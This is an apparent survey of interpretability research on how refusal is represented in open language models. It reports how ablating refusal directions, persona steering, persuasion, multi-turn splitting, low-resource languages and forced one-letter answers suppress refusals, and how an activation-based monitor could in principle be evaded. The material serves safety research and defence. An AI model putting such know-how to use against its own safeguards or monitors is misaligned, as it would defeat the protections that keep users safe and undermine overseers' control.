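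| Model | No ablation | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 65% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Qwen3-8B comes closest to the pattern expected if several directions back each other up. No method for finding a single direction achieved a success rate above 23%, but removing three directions disabled most refusals. Ablating up to ten random directions left its refusal rate unchanged, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the effect. General damage is harder to rule out in Qwen3-1.7B, where ablating random directions raised the success rate from 22% to 45%.

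Winninger suggests that refusal in larger models needs several directions. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Wollschläger and colleagues reached 76.2% with a single direction in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The two families also differ in training, and a reasoning model has more opportunity to reconsider a request before it answers. Winninger estimated the directions at fixed points and did not track how they change during reasoning.

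Adding the main direction in Qwen3-8B made the model refuse harmless requests, but none of the additional directions did this reliably. The second caused refusal only for some requests before the output turned into nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect. Under the definition Wollschläger and colleagues used, those three would not count as refusal directions, although removing them together with the main one disabled more refusals than removing the main one alone.

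Poor estimates could account for some of the apparent robustness. Winninger describes the rule for choosing layers as very basic, and a better choice might have made a single direction more effective. This matters most for Qwen3-14B, where removing even five directions achieved only 19%. That model may have safeguards outside the directions Winninger removed, or the method may have missed the directions that matter. Its MMLU score also fell after ablation, and Winninger could not explain why.

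## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could have a different kind of second safeguard if it registered that a request was harmful separately from deciding to refuse it. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues studied the exceptions, harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

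### Two signals at two points in the prompt

The team compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. Activations at both positions can depend on the whole request, but the models refused fewer harmful requests when the team left out the template tokens after the instruction.

| Model | Refusals with the template tokens | Refusals without them |
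|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The models still refused most requests without these tokens, so the template strengthens refusal but isn't its only source. Part of the drop in refusals may come from the unfamiliar format, since chat models learn to refuse with the template in place.

To find out what each token encodes, the team computed two average activations at every layer, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

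s = cos(activation, refused harmful average) − cos(activation, answered harmless average)

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had answered mostly scored above zero and harmless requests that it had refused mostly scored below zero, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the template the signs reversed, so the activations grouped by refusal. This happened in all three models, although in Llama-2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

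The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, which includes innocent questions with alarming words. Llama-3, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. The answered harmful requests came largely from SORRY-Bench, because the models refused almost everything in the other two collections. Differences between the collections could therefore explain some of the grouping.

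The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for refused and answered requests at the end of the template. In Llama-2, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer in Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The team suggests that models use the harm signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that this signal is not always enough to make them refuse.

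### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Both directions can cause refusal, so counting refusals doesn't show whether they do different things. Zhao and colleagues designed a reply inversion task in which the prompt states what a user wants and asks whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognising harm calls for a word of agreement. The table shows the typical effect of each direction on a harmless request.

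| Direction added | Model's response to the request itself | Model's answer about whether it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers it | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Often refuses | Changes towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The prompt's wording was the same with and without the intervention, so the change in activations must have caused the change in the answer. The grouping of activations does not provide this causal evidence.

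The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because adding it to the earlier tokens alone had almost no effect. The two conditions therefore differ in where the team intervened as well as in the vector. Second, models also use "No" to refuse, so the refusal direction could make that answer more likely without changing the model's judgement of harm. Subtracting this direction tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless requests, which suggests that it affects word choice. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would separate this effect from any effect on judgements of harm. The task gives good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgements of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not.

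Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later tried to repeat the result in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed success. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on the Llama model, which used vectors of equal size and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed none.

### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

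A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Zhao and colleagues averaged harmfulness and refusal scores over all layers and compared them across three kinds of successful jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes and prompting templates, which place the request inside a prepared text, generally pushed the refusal score below zero. In some of these cases the harmfulness score stayed high, so the model answered even though its activations still represented the request as harmful.

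Persuasion, which rewrites the request as a reasonable-sounding argument, sometimes worked differently. It made the harmfulness score negative as well, so the model's activations resembled those for harmless requests. An attack can therefore succeed either by preventing the model from recognising harm or by preventing that recognition from leading to refusal.

The team also fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant replies. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score for those requests barely changed. This kind of training seems to affect how a model responds to harmful requests more than whether it recognises them as harmful.

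### How clear the harm signal is in other models

Reblitz-Richardson studied four open models: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers. In GPT-OSS, the harm signal at the end of the instruction was very clear, with a d-prime of 5.01. This measure compares the gap between two groups with the spread inside them:

d′ = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests) / standard deviation

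If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, with averages five standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about 0.6% of requests.

The cosine similarity between this harm direction and the later refusal direction was 0.16, or an angle of about 81 degrees. The two are nearly perpendicular, so ablating one would remove less than 3% of the other's squared length. Their similarity is still larger than expected by chance, since two random directions in OLMo-3 typically have a cosine similarity of 0.012.

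The similarity between the refusal and harm directions depends heavily on where the researcher measures refusal. In GPT-OSS, their cosine similarity was 0.977 at the end of the instruction, largely because the researcher estimated both directions there from overlapping sets of requests. Within the model's written reasoning, the similarity was 0.49. A low cosine similarity does not mean that the two signals are causally unrelated, since later layers can still compute one from the other.

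Not every model has a harm signal this clear. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the same kind of measure peaked at 0.95 in a multilingual model. Under the bell-curve assumption, a halfway cut-off would misclassify about 32% of requests. The model's harm direction was also nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied refusal, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers.

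### What refusal responds to in different model families

Reblitz-Richardson tested what the refusal signal depends on using interchange patching, which copies part of the activations from one request into the model while it processes another. The requests came in closely matched pairs, such as a plan to embezzle an employer's funds and a plan to handle them honestly. If copying only the harm direction moves the refusal signal nearly as far as copying everything, refusal depends mainly on that direction.

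In OLMo-3, across 42 pairs, copying the harm direction alone reproduced about 33% of the full effect on refusal. Copying a broader set of 16 moral directions, estimated from stories and ethical judgements, reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal and 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 uses the harm signal and little of the model's other moral knowledge. The harm direction leaves about two-thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained, so refusal must also depend on something else. The estimated difference between refusal and moral judgement is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

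The other families don't all follow this pattern.

| Model | Effect on refusal from the harm direction alone | Effect on refusal from the moral directions | Refusals before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 33% | 24% | 57.5% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 54% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 85% | 90.0% → 47.5% |

Llama's refusals seem to draw on much more moral content than OLMo-3's. The measurements come from different layers, but at the layer used for Llama, the moral directions accounted for only 43% of the effect in OLMo-3. Qwen's result falls between the two, but it comes from 19 pairs, too few to tell which model it resembles.

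Ablating the refusal direction in Llama also lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. An attack on refusal in Llama may therefore weaken a second safeguard by damaging part of what the model would need to recognise wrongdoing. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, accuracy stayed within the range that random ablations produced.

GPT-OSS is a further exception, because no single direction cleanly disabled its refusals. Ablating one candidate reversed 4% of them, and ablating another reversed none. Ablating a third removed 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. The patching test has not been run on this model, so the evidence linking harm to refusal is only correlational.

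GPT-OSS's reasoning can also override its first reaction to a request. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that presented harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven. It answered six of ten harmful requests when the inserted reasoning presented them as benign, and five of ten in a repeat test. These samples are small, but they suggest that recognising harm in the prompt doesn't by itself determine whether the model refuses.

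All four models come from one research programme, and other groups have not yet replicated the results. The companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), describes six ways such measurements can give a plausible but wrong number. One is to measure what a decision depends on at a layer after the model has made the decision.

### A persona that suppresses refusal

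A model can also fail to refuse after computing the signal for refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, estimated a "compliant persona" direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant and under contrary instructions. They added this direction at one layer while the models responded to the StrongREJECT requests, then tried removing it at the same layer or a later one.

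| Intervention | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

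Removing a vector at the layer where it was added mostly cancels the addition, so the recovery to 96.8% was close to guaranteed, although Zhong and Li treat it as their strongest evidence that the persona controls whether the model expresses refusal. Removing the vector two layers later is a more informative test, because the intervening layers had already processed it. This still brought back most refusals, while removing a random direction did not.

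In Llama, adding the refusal direction at layers before the persona left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it after the persona raised them to between 42.8% and 65.5%. This fits the idea that the persona blocks a refusal signal that earlier layers produced, although adding the direction early also changed the replies in ways that Zhong and Li could not fully explain.

The persona direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that direct cancellation can't explain the effect. The angle alone doesn't prove this, because a large vector can still remove a fair amount of the refusal signal. A persona defined by its compliance may also partly represent a tendency not to refuse.

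The fall in refusals to 1.6% overstates how much harmful help Llama gave, because the model complied with only 42.2% of the requests. Another 56.2% of its replies were incoherent or only partly revealing. The study did not measure the harmfulness direction, so it can't show whether the model still recognised the requests as harmful. It does show that refusal can depend on something outside the refusal direction, and the persona was not specific to any one kind of harm.

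### Attacks spread over a conversation

An attacker can divide a harmful goal among several messages that each look fairly innocent. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked whether the harm signal persists when a goal is split up this way. They used three published attack methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in conversations of up to ten turns. They estimated harmfulness directions from 100 harmful goals paired with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, running each method 20 times per goal. They then tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection.

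Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on, especially in the middle and late layers. The AUC was generally highest when the model had the full conversation and lower when it had only the latest message. In most settings, harmfulness directions separated their two groups better than refusal-related directions separated theirs, and the two kinds of direction had only weak cosine similarity. The study shows the AUC values only in plots.

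Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't succeed by hiding harm from the model. The rising AUC supports this, but the comparison with refusal is not entirely fair, because their refusal-related direction separates successful attacks from failed ones, and both groups pursue harmful goals. That is probably harder than separating harmful conversations from harmless ones, whatever the model does internally. The harm signal may also grow simply because later messages state the goal more openly, as Husieva and Alvarez suggest. They did not change any activations, so the results are correlational.

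The directions also differed between attack methods. The directions for X-Teaming were nearly perpendicular to those for the other two methods, and a direction usually worked best on the method the team had estimated it from. A detector built from one kind of attack may therefore miss another kind.

### A monitor that acts on the harm signal

Recognising harm doesn't prevent it if the model still answers the request. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a similar problem in languages with little training text. *HARC* proposes training the model so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. Another remedy is to add a separate monitor that measures the model's harm signal and blocks the request if the signal is too strong.

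Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, called Latent Guard, from the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It adds little computation because it uses activations the model already computes. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. Each cell shows Latent Guard's accuracy, then Llama Guard 3's.

| Test cases | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
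| Successful adversarial suffixes | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Successful persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Successful prompting templates | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmful requests answered without an attack | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

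The first four rows contain only requests that had already got past refusal, so they measure how often the monitor works as a second safeguard. Latent Guard caught almost all the adversarial suffixes but missed 25 to 58% of the persuasion attacks. Its advantage over Llama Guard also varied, and Llama Guard did much better on prompting templates in Qwen2. Running both could catch more than either alone if they don't miss the same requests.

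Latent Guard did worse on requests from other sources. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the version for Llama-3 caught 31.7% of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones. If one request in a thousand were unsafe and these rates held, blocking every flagged request would stop about 317 unsafe requests and 165,000 safe ones per million.

On a second collection, which OpenAI had assembled to test content moderation, the version for Qwen2 recognised between 20.0% and 50.9% of the unsafe texts, depending on the category. After the team added a few examples from each category, it recognised between 83.3% and 94.7%. A monitor can therefore be weaker on some categories of harm than on others, even when a single direction controls refusal for all of them. Such a monitor is less likely to fail on every kind of harm at once, but its developer has to anticipate each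 kind.

The monitor shares some weaknesses with refusal because both depend on the same model's activations. If persuasion or an unfamiliar topic keeps the model from recognising harm, the monitor can't detect it and the model is less likely to refuse. An attack that acts only on the template tokens can't lower the harm signal the monitor reads, because those tokens come after the point where it is read. An adversarial suffix comes before that point, so an attacker could in principle search for one that lowers both the harm and refusal signals. Zhao and colleagues tested attacks aimed at the model's refusals, but none designed to evade the monitor as well.

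A monitor also protects only models that a developer runs on its own servers, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the monitor.

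## Other languages, newer models and models trained alike

Most experiments on the refusal direction used English prompts and a few families of open models. They do not show whether the same direction controls refusal for prompts in Thai or Tajik, or whether refusal works the same way in newer models.

### A direction estimated in English

*Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* introduced PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English prompts machine-translated into 13 other languages. The paper's team first measured how often three unmodified models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. They translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard to classify whether each one was a refusal, so replies counted as compliance aren't necessarily harmful. The table shows compliance rates for six of the 14 languages.

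| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The team then ablated a direction estimated only from English prompts. Compliance also rose sharply in the other languages, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Gemma's compliance in Yoruba, already 57%, rose to 87%. Directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages. This suggests that the models' refusal mechanism is largely shared across languages, since removing the English direction should otherwise have left most refusals in Thai or Arabic intact.

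The directions for different languages also had high cosine similarity at the layer and token where the team estimated them, which explains why one can replace another. Adding the English direction reduced compliance, the opposite of ablating it. In Gemma, compliance fell to zero for most languages, but only from 58% to 28% for Yoruba.

### Languages in which models seldom refuse

The study's title limits its claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which a model refuses reliably before any intervention. Yoruba was the only language in the set with very few resources for training language models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian), and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in each language after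 a direction estimated from one of them was removed.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

High figures in the last two columns mean little by themselves, because the model complied with most Bashkir and Tajik requests anyway. Ivanova therefore divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise possible:

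Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Ablating the English direction ended about four-fifths of the model's few refusals of Bashkir requests: (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81. For the Bashkir direction, the same calculation gives −1.30, because the model refused Bashkir requests more often after the ablation than before.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible rise, so the direction must capture part of the refusal signal. Both directions may be poorly estimated. The model refused only 8% of harmful Tajik requests, which left few refusals to estimate a direction from. The comparison also used a layer that suited English, whereas the Bashkir direction most resembled the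 English one several layers later. Translation errors may also have contributed, since Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones.

Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model can refuse in these languages if the signal is strong enough, but harmful requests in them seldom produce one that is.

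The 14-language study suggests that this happens because models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English. It measures separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when activations lie much nearer to their own group than to the other and close to 0 when the groups overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. Poor separation, at least as this score measures it, can't be the whole explanation, because the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba but only 3.5% in German, where the score was lower.

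*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) covers 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by how much training text is available. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the multilingual model Aya-Expanse-8B translations of 385 harmful requests, plus three other versions with altered script or wording. In the two tiers with the most training text, each model refused most requests in 75 to 88% of the combinations of language and version. In the next tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), that share fell to 50% for Qwen and 31% for the other two. The amount of training text is only a rough guide to how often a model refuses, though. With plain translation, Qwen failed to refuse 96% of Swahili requests, while Llama failed to refuse only 15% of Hindi ones.

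For languages in the first three tiers, a probe could recognise harmful requests from the models' activations with an AUC of at least 0.85, even where the models often answered those requests. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probe performed close to chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues therefore distinguish between two problems. In some languages a model represents the harm but activates refusal too weakly, while in others it barely represents the harm. Only the second problem requires teaching the model to recognise harm.

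They also describe refusal across languages as "effectively one-dimensional", but the evidence for this is weaker than the ablation results. They searched for five perpendicular directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in English, and only the first separated them well in other languages. The search began from a refusal direction and penalised later directions that separated the English prompts better than earlier ones, so the method itself caused part of the drop in separation after the first direction. They also didn't test whether ablating or adding any of the five changed refusals.

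### Small models and newer architectures

Results are more mixed for newer models than for other languages. Winninger found that removing one direction had little effect on Qwen3-8B, and Reblitz-Richardson found no direction that cleanly disabled refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, and it reasons before it answers. Either feature, or something else in its training, could explain that result.

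Reblitz-Richardson describes refusal in both GPT-OSS and OLMo-3 as "distributed", in OLMo-3 because the signal is spread over attention heads. This does not mean that OLMo-3 has several refusal directions, since many heads can write to the same one. Ablating one direction in OLMo-3 removed all the refusals.

A replication posted on an online forum found apparent exceptions among much smaller models. Its author estimated directions from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on similar subjects, removed the best one from each model and used another model to score how fully the replies complied. Scores averaged about 96% for Qwen3-1.7B, 90% for Gemma 2B and 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 39% for Phi-3-mini, 21% for Llama-3.2-1B and 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. The author then tested the two smallest Llama models on 500 requests while removing several directions from different layers.

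| Model | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25% | 37% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 34% | 37% |

The author suggests that refusal in these models occupies several directions. Removing more of them helped modestly, but most replies still fell short of compliance with five removed. In the 1B model, the score fell when five directions were removed instead of three, although the five included the original three. Removing more should take away at least as much of the refusal signal, so noise or damage to the model probably affected this result. The author also estimated every direction at the prompt's final token, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched several tokens, so a better single direction may exist. Small size alone can't explain the exceptions, since one direction was enough for Qwen3-1.7B.

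The newer models in these tests are all fairly small by current standards. Winninger's largest was Qwen3-14B, Reblitz-Richardson's was GPT-OSS-20B, and Siu and colleagues' was Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters. The 2024 experiment tested models with up to 72 billion. Outsiders can't run such tests on closed models, because the developers let them send prompts but not read or change activations. They can count how often a closed model refuses in different languages, but they can't tell from that whether one direction controls those refusals.

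### Questions that require a one-letter answer

The form of the reply can also affect refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. They also made open-ended versions by removing the answer options, and sampled each eight or ten times. The models refused many of the open-ended questions but almost never refused when they had to answer with a letter, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended samples.

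The models also picked the correct letter about as often for questions they tended to refuse as for the others. A multiple-choice score on this benchmark therefore measures what a model knows, not whether it would refuse to explain it. A single letter helps a user much less than a full explanation, so these results don't show that the models would provide dangerous instructions.

In Llama, the team compared each question's activations with a refusal direction estimated from a separate set of prompts. Questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 in that form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. The similarity was about 0.03 for harmless control prompts and about 0.34 for clearly harmful ones. The multiple-choice format thus suppressed most of the refusal signal. The pattern was much weaker and noisier in Qwen3-8B, and the team calls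 that result only suggestive.

They then disabled the attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter. In Llama, disabling ten heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of the word that usually opens a refusal from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but 0.05 is a low probability, so these heads account for only a small part of the lost refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues trace the effect to the instruction about the answer's format, which made a similar difference whether it came from the system prompt or the user.

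Making models answer by choosing a letter suppressed refusal similarly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This result is relevant to a gap in the CatQA experiments, which had no category for chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't show whether models have a separate safeguard for those subjects, because the format could suppress several safeguards at once.

### One hundred and fifty models with related training

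Different models might also fail on the same prompts, in which case an attack on one would threaten them all. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* tested this with 150 models of one billion parameters each. The models came from 25 data recipes, each a way of selecting training text. Each recipe had three base models with different pretraining seeds, which determine both the starting weights and the order of the text. Each base model was then safety-trained in two separate runs that differed only in the order of the examples.

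The team calls two models built on the same base model "twins." Comparing twins with models that share only a training recipe shows how much depends on the particular pretraining run. The team sampled 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 published jailbreak prompts, calculated how often each prompt got past refusal, and correlated these rates between models.

Since 20 replies give only a noisy estimate, even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. The team corrected for this by dividing the measured correlation r by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities:

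corrected r = r / √(ρₐρ_b)

A model's reliability, ρ, measures how well its rates from half the replies agree with those from the other half, adjusted to the full 20 replies. If twins have a measured correlation of 0.93 and each has a reliability of 0.944, the corrected correlation is 0.93 / 0.944, or about 0.985. The table's last column gives the share of prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten and did the same to the other.

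| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably break both |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Safety training only | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the pretraining run affected which prompts worked much more than changing the data recipe did. Even when a run was repeated with the same seed on other hardware, the resulting models had a correlation of only about 0.84 with models built on the original run, apparently because small numerical differences build up during training. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of twin pairs, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just a recipe.

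The correlation of 0.811 is high, so the models tend to fail on the same prompts, although the title can give the impression that their failures are unrelated. The 10% of prompts that broke one model most often broke another model trained with the same recipe about 93% as often. A second model from a new training run would therefore be a weak backup against the most effective attacks.

The judge, WildGuard, missed many refusals on jailbreak prompts. Correcting for these errors lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Such errors could make twins look more alike, because twins tend to give similar replies. Two of the study's authors therefore labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, and twins were still more alike than other pairs.

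### A shared weakness in each of twelve models

For the ablation test, the team used twelve models from one data recipe, four for each of three pretraining runs. They estimated a refusal direction for each model and tested it on harmful requests without any jailbreak text. The models failed to refuse 22 to 30% of these requests before ablation and 80 to 98% afterwards, or 2.81 to 4.29 times as many. Ablating random directions changed the rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points. In ten models the rate after ablation was at least 92%, so it is unlikely that a large category of harm kept a separate safeguard intact.

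The doubling in all twelve depends on choosing the best layer and token separately for each model. When the team used the same layer and token throughout, two models fell short. One failed to refuse 44.8% of requests under the common setting and 95.4% under its own. For the other, the figures were 43.4% and 97.0%. Someone who had tried only the common setting might have concluded that refusal in these models needed several directions. The same mistake could explain some of the forum results for Llama-3.2.

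In five of the twelve models, no candidate direction passed all the selection filters, so the team dropped the filter that limits changes to a model's predictions on harmless prompts. Almost all replies after ablation were coherent, but in those five models the direction may affect more than refusal.

Directions from twins were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Directions from different pretraining runs were nearly perpendicular, and removing one run's direction from another run's model had almost no effect on refusal. The models may still refuse by the same mechanism, because each pretraining run starts from different random weights and two models can therefore represent the same information along different axes.

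To test this, the team ran both models on the same texts and found the rotation that best aligned their activations. They applied it to one model's refusal direction and removed the rotated direction from the other model. On average, this had 90% of the effect of removing that model's own direction, compared with 4% when they fitted the rotation to mismatched texts. The method met the team's criterion in 11 of the 12 models. In one group of models, the fit seems to have relied heavily on the chat-template tokens that every prompt shares, so the rotation may not match the models' representations in general.

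The ablation and the jailbreak comparison support separate claims. A single direction can control refusal across many kinds of harm in each model, even if the models don't all fail on the same prompts. Suppose models A and B each refuse only when the signal along their own refusal direction is above 3. If a jailbreak prompt lowers the signal to 2 in A and to 4 in B, A will answer and B will refuse. Ablating each model's own direction would still stop both from refusing anything.

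The activations partly support this account. When two models from the same recipe differed in how often they refused a prompt, the one with the stronger signal along its refusal direction tended to refuse it more. Across 72 pairs, the difference in signal at a late layer had a corrected correlation of 0.575 with the difference in refusals. At the layer and token that the team had fixed earlier, the correlation was 0.306. The refusal direction therefore accounts for some of the variation in which prompts work, but leaves much of it unexplained. The models are also far smaller than the chat models people normally use, and they answered more than a fifth of plain harmful requests even before ablation.

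## Where the shared direction comes from and whether training can spread it

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) explores whether refusals of different kinds of harm overlap because the example refusals used in training often begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", however different the requests are. Each example would then push the model's activations in much the same way, and one direction could come to carry refusals of every kind. If this is right, developers could make refusal harder to ablate by varying how the example refusals begin.

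Labunets tested the idea in OLMo-2 1B, a small open chat model whose developers also published versions from earlier stages of its training.

### How the first word of a refusal changes activations

In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of an example reply, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Labunets analyses only the first token. If the example refusal begins with the token r, and the model gives that token a probability of p(r), the loss is

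loss = −log p(r)

The loss is zero when the model is certain of the correct token and grows as p(r) falls.

The gradient of the loss is the change in an activation that would raise the loss fastest, so training favours the opposite change. At the last layer, the gradient has a simple form. The model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a token becomes more probable as the activation extends further along that token's vector. Let w(r) be the output vector of r, and let w̄ be the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives their tokens. Then

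gradient = w̄ − w(r)

push = −gradient = w(r) − w̄

Training on an example refusal pushes the activation towards the first word of that refusal and away from the words the model predicted. The topic of the request matters here only if it changes the model's predictions. If the model predicts the same words after a fraud request and a weapons request, and both example refusals begin with the same word, the two pushes are identical.

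For example, suppose the output vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "I", (0, 1, 0) for "Sure" and (0, 0, 1) for "Sorry", and the model is almost certain to begin with "Sure". A refusal that begins with "I" gives a push of about (1, −1, 0), whatever the request is about, and one that begins with "Sorry" gives about (0, −1, 1).

Training can't apply this push directly, because it changes the model's weights rather than its activations. For a small training step on one example,

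change in activation ≈ η × J × Jᵀ × push

η is the size of the step, and J, the Jacobian, gives how much each number in the activation changes in response to each weight. J differs between requests, so identical pushes can change activations in different ways. Labunets therefore measured the changes by taking one tiny training step on each example, recording how far the activation moved, and restoring the original weights.

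### Measuring concentration with stable rank

The explanation requires these changes to be concentrated along few directions, and Labunets measures this with stable rank. Take a set of vectors and find the line that captures the most of their total squared length. Call the squared length along that line s₁, the squared length along the next best line at right angles to it s₂, and so on. Then

stable rank = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …) / s₁

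If all the vectors lie along one line, the stable rank is 1. For the four invented harm directions in the earlier effective rank example, it is 104/100, or 1.04. Unlike effective rank, stable rank doesn't require choosing a threshold.

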